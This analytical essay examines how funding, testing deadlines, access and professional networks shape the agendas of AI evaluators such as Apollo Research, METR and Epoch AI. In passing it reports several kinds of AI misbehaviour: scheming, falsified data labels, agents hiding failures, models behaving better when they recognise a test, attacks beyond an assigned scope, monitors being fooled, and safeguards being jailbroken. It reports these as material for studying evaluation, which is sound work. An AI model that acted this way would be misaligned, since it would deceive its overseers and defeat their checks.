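Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The benchmark measures a capability that developers want to improve, not one of the dangers in their safety frameworks. It is still useful evidence here because Epoch has been unusually open about how a customer came to pay for it.

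Epoch had the idea before it had OpenAI's money. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems, which became the core of the benchmark, and later more problems of even greater difficulty. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms:

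- OpenAI owns the 300 problems and can see their solutions, apart from the solutions to a final set of 50.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It obtained this only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

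Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more, and promised that in future it would disclose sponsorship and data access from the start.

Funding came in a similar order for a newer project on unsolved mathematical problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* records that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported a pilot in December 2025, and that OpenAI paid for work on a verifier for the project in 2026. In both projects, a private backer or a philanthropy paid for the trial before a developer provided money. If this happens often, developers may have less influence over which ideas people try than over which become large projects.

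Epoch prefers to work with organisations that make important decisions about AI, and says they give it useful feedback on "what is most important to work on". It insists on editorial independence, charges at least as much as industry consultants, and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Its listed grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. With that support, Epoch could probably survive losing any one developer, even if that ended a particular benchmark.

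### Accenture and Anthropic

The newest example of demand coming first is also the clearest. On 18 September 2026, soon after promising to bring in embedded evaluators, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic said the work would include alignment assessments, tests of safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

Accenture is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, which is about 130 times the grant that started Apollo. Investors liked the plan, and Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation As Safety* (2026). Accenture can hire with a customer already committed, unlike a small evaluator that has to guess at demand.

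Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and had already contributed to Anthropic's biology tests by November 2025. Anthropic says Accenture will also bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which most specialist evaluators lack. That could draw attention to failures in ordinary offices that no safety framework lists.

Accenture might not pursue a subject that Anthropic disliked. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so both companies have a commercial relationship to protect. The partnership is less than three months old, too new to show what Accenture will choose to study.

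The five histories compare as follows:

| Organisation | Starting point | Developers it has worked for | Other money | Led or followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception by AI, from 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others | Donors, governments, investors | Led on the subject, then grew with demand |
| SecureBio | Biological risk | Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Mainly donors | Led on the tests, followed on some services |
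| Irregular | Computer security | OpenAI, Anthropic | Investors | Both |
| Epoch AI | Trends in AI; a donor-funded pilot | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic | Mainly donors | Led on the idea, depended on OpenAI for scale |
| Accenture | Consulting; Faculty's earlier testing | Anthropic | Its other business | Mostly followed |

### The case that vendors lead

Developers can't order a test that nobody has thought of, and several tests in these histories existed before developers adopted them. Apollo is again the best evidence. It tested four OpenAI releases for scheming between OpenAI's first safety framework and the April 2025 revision, which listed sandbagging and attempts to undermine safeguards. It had also advised developers on their frameworks. OpenAI may have made the change for other reasons, but the order of events suggests that evaluators influenced which tests their customers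 asked for.

Evaluators can also create customers by lobbying, publishing alarming results and helping to write policies. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* puts its 2025 work under the heading "Shaping research agendas", and in January 2026 the company announced that it intended to build and shape the market for AI safety. A company has reasons to describe itself this way, but SecureBio's advice to NIST makes the same point without self-promotion.

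If this account is right, donors have a good deal of influence over the field's agenda, because a couple of million dollars was enough to start Apollo.

### How demand can still decide which inventions grow

Developers can change what the field studies by helping some evaluators grow faster than others, even if no evaluator changes its subject. Suppose there are 20 new evaluators, each with ten staff and founders who care about a different danger. Developers buy tests for four of the dangers. Those four evaluators double in size each year for two years, while the other 16 stay the same size. Each group now employs 160 people, so the share of the field's staff working on the dangers that interest developers has risen from 20% to 50%.

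The dates in these histories are therefore compatible with a lot of customer influence. The reply also fits the contrast between the two halves of Apollo's agenda, and how OpenAI's money turned Epoch's pilot into a large benchmark.

The reply fits Epoch's finances less well, because Epoch's largest listed grant came from a donor and went to general support rather than to a test that a developer wanted. The reply may also be impossible to disprove, since its defenders can attribute any successful evaluator's growth to demand after the fact. To be of much use, it has to yield a testable prediction, such as that evaluators with developer contracts will grow faster than equally well-funded evaluators without them.

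Nobody can test that prediction with the five organisations described here, because all of them found customers. If six groups had started work on emotional dependence in 2023 and all had closed for lack of contracts, their closure would be strong evidence that demand matters, but they would not appear in a list of successful vendors. Similarly, if a dozen groups had started work on biology and only SecureBio had prospered, its success would owe more to its own qualities than to developers' interest in biology.

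Open Philanthropy, under its old name or its new one, supported Apollo, SecureBio and Epoch, so the cases are also not independent of one another. The founders' choices of subjects that developers came to want may partly reflect one donor's judgement about which subjects mattered. And since Apollo's founders hoped for contracts from the beginning, they may have had buyers in mind even when choosing a subject years before the first sale.

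A better study would begin with all the groups that received start-up money. Open Philanthropy and Manifund publish their grants, so researchers could list every new evaluation group they funded from, say, 2022 to 2024 and record its original subject. They could then find out which groups won work from developers, and which grew, closed or changed direction. The list would still leave out anyone who had an idea for a test but saw no prospect of a customer and never applied for a grant.

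## How deadlines and report formats favour some methods

Evaluation vendors must deliver results on time and in a form the customer can use. Developers often want those results within days or weeks of handing over a near-final model, so vendors benefit from preparing as much as they can beforehand.

### What a short deadline rewards

A method fits an engagement if

setup after the model arrives + running time + analysis + writing ≤ testing window.

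Suppose a vendor has 15 working days. It can use an existing automated test suite that takes two days to connect to the model, five to run, four to analyse and two to write up, but it doesn't have time for a suite that it must first spend 20 days designing.

Before a model arrives, vendors can write scenarios about dangers that earlier models posed, but they can't know about odd habits the new model picked up in training. Tight deadlines therefore favour general tests over investigations of one model's peculiarities. General tests that need only ordinary access can also be reused on every developer's models.

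Some research can't be sold on these terms. Tracing where a behaviour came from may take months, even for a vendor with access to training records. A study of how a year of using AI changes people's judgement takes at least a year, and recruiting people for even a short controlled trial can take all the time available. New theory, such as an account of when a model's goals survive further training, has no predictable delivery date and may never produce a score. Slow answers deter customers much as they deterred drug companies from long cancer trials.

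Report formats also favour old tests over new ones. A system card typically gives an outside evaluator a few paragraphs, and readers want to know how the new model compares with the last one. A new test has no earlier scores, so a vendor that replaces its test can no longer make that comparison. For six OpenAI releases in a row, from November 2025 to July 2026, Apollo Research reported on deception, in-context scheming and sabotage. It reached nearly identical conclusions for the last two releases, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no evidence of substantially more risk from scheming than in the comparison models.

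Repeating a test can be worthwhile even when it has a known flaw. Apollo Research says its in-context scheming suite measures both models' ability to scheme and their inclination to do so, that the two are "hard to disentangle", and that it knew this when it published the original study. But running the same suite on two versions of Claude Opus 4 showed that the released version schemed half as often as an early one when neither was prompted towards a goal.

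### Testimony about testing time

The best-known complaint about testing time dates from April 2025. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises a Financial Times story of 11 April in which eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. Testing of GPT-4 had taken six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which attributes the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI says it also shared early versions of o3, the model then under test, so some outsiders may have started before the final rush.

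AEF-1, written by Stosz and colleagues and published by the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite it for reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics under evaluation. By that standard, access sufficient for a quick capability test could be inadequate for a study of how a behaviour arose.

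Access windows range from less than a week to more than 20 business days, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say longer windows let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and rerun the tests.

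In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting days to test a model when they had once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they could not make up the lost time by running more tests at once. Two months later, Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.

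The three-day figure appears in OpenAI's own system card, so it does not depend on the word of testers, who have an interest in asking for more time. Others have had longer, such as METR, which had ten business days for Claude Mythos 5.1.

None of this testimony shows directly that deadlines change evaluators' methods, but the Astra card comes closer. UK AISI completed four tests of monitorability in which the model answered questions or solved problems, but could not complete those in which the model acted as an agent. It told OpenAI that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. The unfinished tests would have shown more about whether Astra could get past monitors in practice.

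The same card also describes a counterexample, a new test that UK AISI built for Astra, modelled on recent cases in which AI agents had tried to slip malicious code into public software. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. So an evaluator can respond to a new danger on a short schedule, at least if, like UK AISI, it has public funding and existing software for simulating the environment.

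A commercial vendor may find it easier to sell a harder version of a familiar test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that he had been asked for a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, using serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, well above the $600,000 that the vendor in the break-even example spent to enter a new domain.

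### One question in three weeks and in four months

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its coding agent hides failures from the person who assigned the work. This is a propensity question, since any capable agent could hide a failure. The figures in this example are invented.

In a three-week engagement, the vendor connects the model to 40 existing scenarios, each with an impossible task, and runs each scenario 50 times. The model hides its failure in 60 of the 2,000 runs, or 3%, compared with 6% for the previous model. The staff spend the remaining days reading transcripts, trying different wording in a few prompts and writing a page for the system card.

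The results show that the agent sometimes hides failures without being told to, and that it does this half as often as its predecessor in these scenarios, but they don't show why the rate fell. The agent might be more honest, or it might have learned that impossible tasks are usually tests.

With four months, the vendor can run the same scenarios on versions of the model that the developer saved during training. It can also build more realistic scenarios from the company's past coding sessions. It finds the following rates of concealment:

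| Version of the model | Original scenarios | Scenarios built from real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2% | 2% |
| Midway through training | 9% | 9% |
| Final | 3% | 8% |

The three-week team saw only the 3% in the bottom row. The longer study shows that concealment rose during training and then fell mainly in situations that resembled the vendor's tests. To find out why, the team examines the training data from the first half. An automatic grader gave full marks to agents that claimed success without checking their work. The developer later noticed the dishonest reports and added examples of candid ones, but never fixed the grader.

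The vendor can now tell the developer the likely cause and warn that the remedy only partly worked. To prove that the grader was responsible, the developer would have to repeat part of the training with a corrected grader, which it might consider too expensive. Even that would not show how hidden failures affect users over several years, or whether the next model will behave the same way.

Vendors also hire different people for the two jobs. The short one needs people who can write scenarios and build software that runs and scores them quickly. The long one needs people who understand reinforcement learning, can search unfamiliar training data and can question the engineers who made the decisions. A vendor that can sell only three-week jobs has little reason to employ the second group.

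Short tests are better at finding failures than at showing that a failure is gone. According to Transformer, UK AISI needed only six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that got past an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards on all kinds of requests, but it could not verify the final version.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes quick standard tests less informative. In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. Astra's lower rate is hard to interpret because, across Apollo's tests, its written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest.

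The low rates of misbehaviour that Apollo reported were the kind of numbers a system card can use. But Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing window, they were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Running the test more often wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and misbehaves at a rate p when it doesn't, evaluators will observe misbehaviour at the rate

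r = (1 − a)p.

If r, the measured rate of misbehaviour, is 0.17% and the model recognised half of the tests, it would misbehave 0.34% of the time when it doesn't suspect anything, which is still low. If it recognised 99% of them, that rate would be 17%. Nobody knows the true value of a, the share of tests recognised, because Apollo counted only the awareness that Astra put into words. A million more runs would give a more precise estimate of r but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about a.

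Models' awareness of being tested seems to affect their behaviour. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn, described experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Astra isn't an isolated case. In October 2026 Apollo reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier models but recognised tests significantly more often, once writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This recognition reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement.

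More realistic tests can help, but they often need material that only the developer has. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with Astra. It could reconstruct the real conversations and files, which an outsider with ordinary access would have to invent. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, though this figure isn't strictly comparable with Apollo's because OpenAI measured awareness differently. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

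Evaluation awareness lowers the value of the reusable tests that short deadlines encouraged vendors to build. Apollo made evaluations its second priority, which suggests that a vendor can respond by changing its research. But a vendor without donors or investors might have to keep selling the old tests while it develops better ones.

### Risks that arise before the final version

Apollo Research's broader criticism is that even a well-designed test of the final model can come too late. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that a scheming model escapes detection if it chooses its moments well and overseers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Such a model might have schemed more openly earlier in training, before it learned to hide its goals. Apollo is "very uncertain" about this but thinks scheming is likely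 to be substantially easier to detect during training.

On 29 September, Apollo Research applied the argument to the Hugging Face attack. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Testing only before public releases would not have covered the internal model.

Apollo's reassuring assessment of Sol appeared on 9 July, and the attack became public later that month. The assessment may still have been correct, because it concerned catastrophic scheming and OpenAI says its models were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. But anyone who read the assessment as a general judgement of Sol's safety would have been misled.

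Apollo intends to do this work itself, but UK AISI, which sells nothing to developers, had earlier argued similarly for testing at intervals throughout a model's life.

Vendors also struggle to acquire the skills for this work. Apollo describes a "chicken-and-egg scenario" in which evaluators can't learn to assess training runs without access to them, and developers hesitate to give access to evaluators who haven't yet learned. Standard tests don't have this problem, because vendors can practise them on any public model.

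### Why developers want speed and comparable results

Tests of a near-final model can delay its release, and a developer may lose customers to a rival while it waits. Charnock and colleagues add that longer evaluations take more staff time to supervise. Developers also worry about theft. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends limiting the number of queries and the duration of access to sensitive material, such as a model's hidden reasoning, to make it harder to extract secrets in bulk.

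Testing late also makes sense for safety, because the public will use the final version. The early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed more than the released one, so a report on the early version alone would have made the product look worse than it was. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses that an evaluator has tested. If so, every update calls for more testing, and vendors that can repeat their tests cheaply will be best placed to provide it.

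Governments, like developers, want comparable results. An international network of nine countries and the European Union develops shared ways of measuring AI. In July 2026 it published guidance for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), which covers only automated evaluations. According to UK AISI, participants in a related discussion asked how flexible report templates should be, given the variety of evaluations they might have to cover. A template that every customer accepted would save vendors time but make unusual research harder to sell.

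### Embedded work and the checking of claims

Embedded placements remove much of the time pressure. Apollo points out that evaluators can study a training run while it is running, so they needn't delay the release. OpenAI's pilots, which last six weeks to four months, should leave time for some of the work in the longer example. Vendors then have a reason to hire people who can investigate training as well as people who can write tests.

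But embedding may also create demand for a new fixed format. At the end of September Apollo proposed that embedded evaluations should centre on specific claims, and on 1 October it set out four claims about scheming that every safety case should make. If several developers adopt the same four, evaluators can reuse their checklists, interview questions and methods of searching records. Apollo would welcome some standardisation, since it says specialist expertise is worth building only if outside assessments of training become normal across several companies.

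Apollo's proposals for assessing training runs also begin with the most standardised work. Apollo wants developers to start straight away with a fixed set of tests, which the evaluator supplies and the developer runs on its own intermediate models. It considers direct access "strictly more useful" because evaluators can change their tests in response to what they find. But developers could stop at the first stage, and vendors would have another reusable product to sell and little reason to build the skills needed for later stages.

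Vendors are still likely to learn more from checking claims than from running the same tests again. An evaluator who must judge whether a company's monitors would catch sabotage has to learn how those monitors work and where they fail. In its assignment at OpenAI, METR can go further and choose its own priorities within a training run. Kalkar and colleagues are more pessimistic about embedding as a whole, and warn that evaluation on developers' terms will reinforce a narrow, developer-centred purpose.

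Placing evaluators inside an AI company, even on generous terms, does little for research on users. GovAI's proposal for embedded assessments concentrates on model alignment and on the monitoring and security controls for AI agents inside the company. A researcher who wants to follow users for several years needs their consent and long-term funding more than a placement at OpenAI.

New laws could make evaluations less dependent on release dates. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress would require an assessment every six months. Vendors who know a year in advance that an audit is coming can plan studies that take months, although the Illinois audits will cover only catastrophic risks.

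## What evaluators study when developers do not pay

Evaluators funded by donations or public money are a useful comparison group. If they study the same subjects as vendors who sell to developers, developers' payments can't be the only reason those subjects get studied. METR is a good first case because it takes no fees from developers but has worked with most of the large ones.

### METR's funding and agenda

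METR gets nearly all its income from donors and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people at the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it was once open to them within limits. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for more than a hundred of the $600,000 test suites in the break-even example, so METR can take up a new subject without waiting for a customer.

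METR still relies on developers for large amounts of free model use. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs. It treats a charitable grant as the evaluator's own for the period it covers, and a provider's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. By that standard, METR controls its payroll but not all the computing its research uses.

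METR's central question is whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR's *Why donate?* reports that this length doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly 1,250-fold in six years (2^(72/7)).

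METR also checks developers' reasoning about risk. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. In the latest, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

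This agenda is close to what developers request, partly because METR influenced the requests. In September 2023, METR, then still a project of the Alignment Research Center, set out the basic components of responsible scaling policies, an early form of safety framework. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. Some of the demand for threshold tests therefore began with METR, which wasn't selling them.

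### Work a developer would be unlikely to order

METR's trial of AI tools for programmers is the clearest example of a project that needed another source of money. A company that sells coding assistants would have little reason to pay for a public test of whether they slow people down. In the trial, experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects and could use AI tools on some tasks but not others. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with the tools, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster.

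METR called the result a snapshot of early 2025, and its November estimate of a large speed-up at Anthropic shows how quickly such a figure goes out of date. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may stay relevant longer, since many studies of AI at work rely on asking people how much AI helps them.

Even here, METR studied a subject that developers care about. It ran the trial to get early warning that AI was speeding up AI research, a risk that several developers' safety frameworks cover. Donor funding seems to have given METR more freedom in its methods, and in the results it could risk finding, than in its subject.

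Comparisons across companies are also hard to sell. Every developer can use a trend in time horizons, so none has much reason to pay for it. METR can produce much of this work without anyone's permission. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability evaluations, which use public models.

METR's early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI needed permission, and no single company could have supplied the material for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR relied on evidence such as the companies' own use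 of agents, reported incidents and cheating on its tasks. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which are among the easiest for a vendor to deliver in a short engagement.

A developer might well have paid for one part of that exercise. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as an AI agent and trying to get past the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In October 2026 METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitors, which a METR staff member carried out with someone from Redwood Research. This donor-funded test came a month before OpenAI announced its preliminary agreement with METR on monitors.

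### Government and philanthropic agendas

UK AISI does not need developers' fees either, yet its recent tests of cyberattack, biological safeguards, misalignment and monitorability all match developers' requests. The institute's earlier call for new evaluations, now closed, was subtitled "Extreme Risks from Frontier AI". The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Union, pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control.

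Governments have sometimes paid for evaluations outside developers' priorities. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers translated test data into Kiswahili and built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which none of the developers' lists singles out. Kenya did not control the testing, however, and Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models.

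Philanthropists' priorities are easiest to see in a request for proposals on capability evaluation that Open Philanthropy issued in early 2025. It offered grants of typically $200,000 to $5 million and set a deadline of 1 April 2025, so the request predates OpenAI's revised safety framework and everything OpenAI asked for in 2026. Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks for four capabilities of AI agents:

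- doing AI research and development
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar, hostile environments
- undermining human oversight, for instance through scheming or persuasion
- cyberattack

Biological weapons were not on the list, though Open Philanthropy would consider other capabilities if applicants could show that a particular catastrophe depended on them.

Open Philanthropy asked for evaluations that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more use for a test that can rule the risk out. Open Philanthropy also offered to fund work on two subjects with no obvious commercial customer: the science of evaluation, including whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and better ways to give outsiders secure access to models.

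The table compares these agendas with developers' requests. It is incomplete, so a dash doesn't mean that nobody there works on the subject.

| Subject | METR | Government bodies | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Do developers request it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | – | UK AISI | Only with a specific argument | Yes |
| Cyberattack | – | UK AISI | Yes | Yes |
| AI research by AI | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
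| Deception, misalignment and loss of control | Yes | UK AISI, European AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Developers' monitoring and safety evidence | Yes | UK AISI | – | Yes |
| Methods of evaluation | Yes | UK AISI | Yes | Partly |
| Effects of AI tools on people's work | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| Better access for evaluators | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Fraud and phishing | – | UK AISI, with Singapore and Kenya | – | – |

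At least one funder or evaluator outside the developers' market has taken up each of the five subjects that developers clearly request. So people can study these subjects without developers' fees, though the fees may still determine how many people do.

### New laws as future customers

Three American measures from 2026, all centred on catastrophic risk, give some idea of what evaluators' future customers will want. Only SB 315, in Illinois, is law. It requires outside audits from 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish summaries of their audits. The other two are federal proposals, the FRONTIER AI Act and a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which licensed organisations would assess frontier developers or their models twice a year.

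Other states left the choice of risks more open but created less demand for evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues list a Connecticut pilot programme in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems for harms that the state chooses. An Ohio bill would let licensed evaluators choose which risks to assess. Both schemes are voluntary for the companies whose systems would be assessed. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for evaluators but does not require developers to hire one. A vendor deciding whom to recruit would find most of the guaranteed future work in catastrophic risk.

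Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, with the potential to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. These are close to the dangers in developers' own frameworks. If Congress adopted such a bill, it would write a developer's priorities into law, and even evaluators who took only public money would follow them.

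A Fortune (2026) commentary argued that the FRONTIER AI Act would turn verification into a field of its own, attracting engineers, cybersecurity researchers, auditors and eventually insurers. That is plausible, but a legal duty can also produce a lot of narrow work. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools and seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

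### Agreement about the dangers

The agendas might overlap because these dangers are the most important, in which case people from other backgrounds should reach a similar list when they see the evidence. They might also overlap because evaluators and developers share networks and views. In that case, people with shared careers and funders should tend to agree even where nobody needs access. Or they might overlap because evaluators depend on developers for access, in which case evaluators who can do without it should be studying something else.

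Events in 2026 gave people good reasons to worry about loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents. Slowing training hurts a company commercially, so it is better evidence of real concern than a decision to fund a test. Concern is also widespread among the public. In a September Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

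But the evidence does not establish which risks matter most. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and says it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. In its exercise with the four companies, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken drastic action to gain long-term power. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about which risks are key. Some of that disagreement is about values, since people who accept the same facts can still differ over how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against everyday harms.

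Timing also limits this explanation. Apollo Research and Open Philanthropy chose their subjects before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't have caused the choice, although they may have shown that they chose well.

### Shared networks

The Center for Democracy and Technology made the best-known version of the networks argument in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues quote it as finding "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and staff at frontier AI companies. The two groups often know the same people and belong to "similar schools of thought" about AI risk, which could produce an intellectual "monoculture".

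Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces connections among AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI and run a programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman concludes that placing a charity between a company's investors and an evaluator does not make the evaluator independent. Tracing these personal and funding ties can't show that any of them changed what an evaluator chose to study.

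Open Philanthropy's request is better evidence on that point because it records where some of the funder's ideas came from. At least four of its research questions came directly from a UK AISI list of priorities for academic work. The request also recommended UK AISI's testing software and cited work by METR as useful. Its list of dangerous capabilities drew on an article by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025. A government institute, a charity and a developer can therefore arrive at similar lists without working independently, so counting the lists as three separate judgements would exaggerate the agreement.

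People outside these circles often study other topics. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects, which included tests of performance in African languages, a critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in higher education. This supports the networks explanation only weakly, because Adan and colleagues selected projects that concerned African languages, institutions, users or settings.

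A shared outlook can also affect what evaluators take for granted. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of evaluators, argues that they assume companies may proceed until someone proves a particular system dangerous. In the writer's experience, people closer to AI companies find it less obvious that the companies should bear the burden of proof. This is one person's impression, and safety cases now put some of that burden on developers. But evaluators who accept the assumption will tend to build tests for dangerous capabilities and will have less reason to study what a convincing proof of safety must contain.

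### Dependence on access

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show that a developer can have control over what an evaluator publishes without paying for the work. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's reasoning. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic's rights were narrower in November, when it could redact only non-public information, but it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but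 readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

A developer can have influence without using such rights. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, AEF-1, cannot stop an evaluator's hope of future access from affecting a current assessment. If an evaluator avoided a subject for that reason, outsiders would see only that nobody had proposed a study of it.

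Several facts count against access as the main reason evaluators study what they do. Redwood Research studies misaligned AI, although its head says it depends little on official relationships with developers. Open Philanthropy did not need access to any model to write its list. METR can use public tools for research like its time horizons and programmer trial, which concern the same broad risks as its work inside companies. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold suggests that an evaluator can publish conclusions that displease the developer hosting it.

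Access better explains how deeply evaluators can study a subject once they have chosen it. Adan and colleagues found that African teams who designed their own evaluations but didn't control the computing, data or models behind them never achieved more than partial independence. METR is far richer than those teams, but it too can examine a company's training or monitoring only on terms the company accepts.

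The evidence suggests that shared views shaped the original agenda more than payment or access did, and that developers, by controlling access, now decide which parts of it outsiders can pursue inside companies. It doesn't establish whether the agenda came from shared views or from a correct judgement about the dangers, because a close-knit group may also be right.

### Leicht's proposal to separate testers from those who direct them

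Leicht points out that the donors behind many evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so these groups are in effect campaigning for laws that would create work for evaluators with the same donors. Opponents can easily exploit this. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost political support because of it.

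Under Leicht's proposal, evaluation companies would become ordinary businesses with less of a mission of their own. Government institutes, civil society groups and others with no stake in the industry would direct the companies' work by hiring them. A consumer organisation could order a study of whether AI models flatter users from the same company that tests models for cyberattack risks.

Vendors with no mission would study whatever customers ordered, so customers would matter more. The benefit would come from customers with more varied interests, and it would disappear if the new customers hired from the same circles as the old ones. The drawback would be losing research that evaluators start themselves, such as METR's programmer trial or Apollo's first tests of deception. Leicht acknowledges that donors who care about safety have paid for forward-looking work that the commercial market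 can't support.

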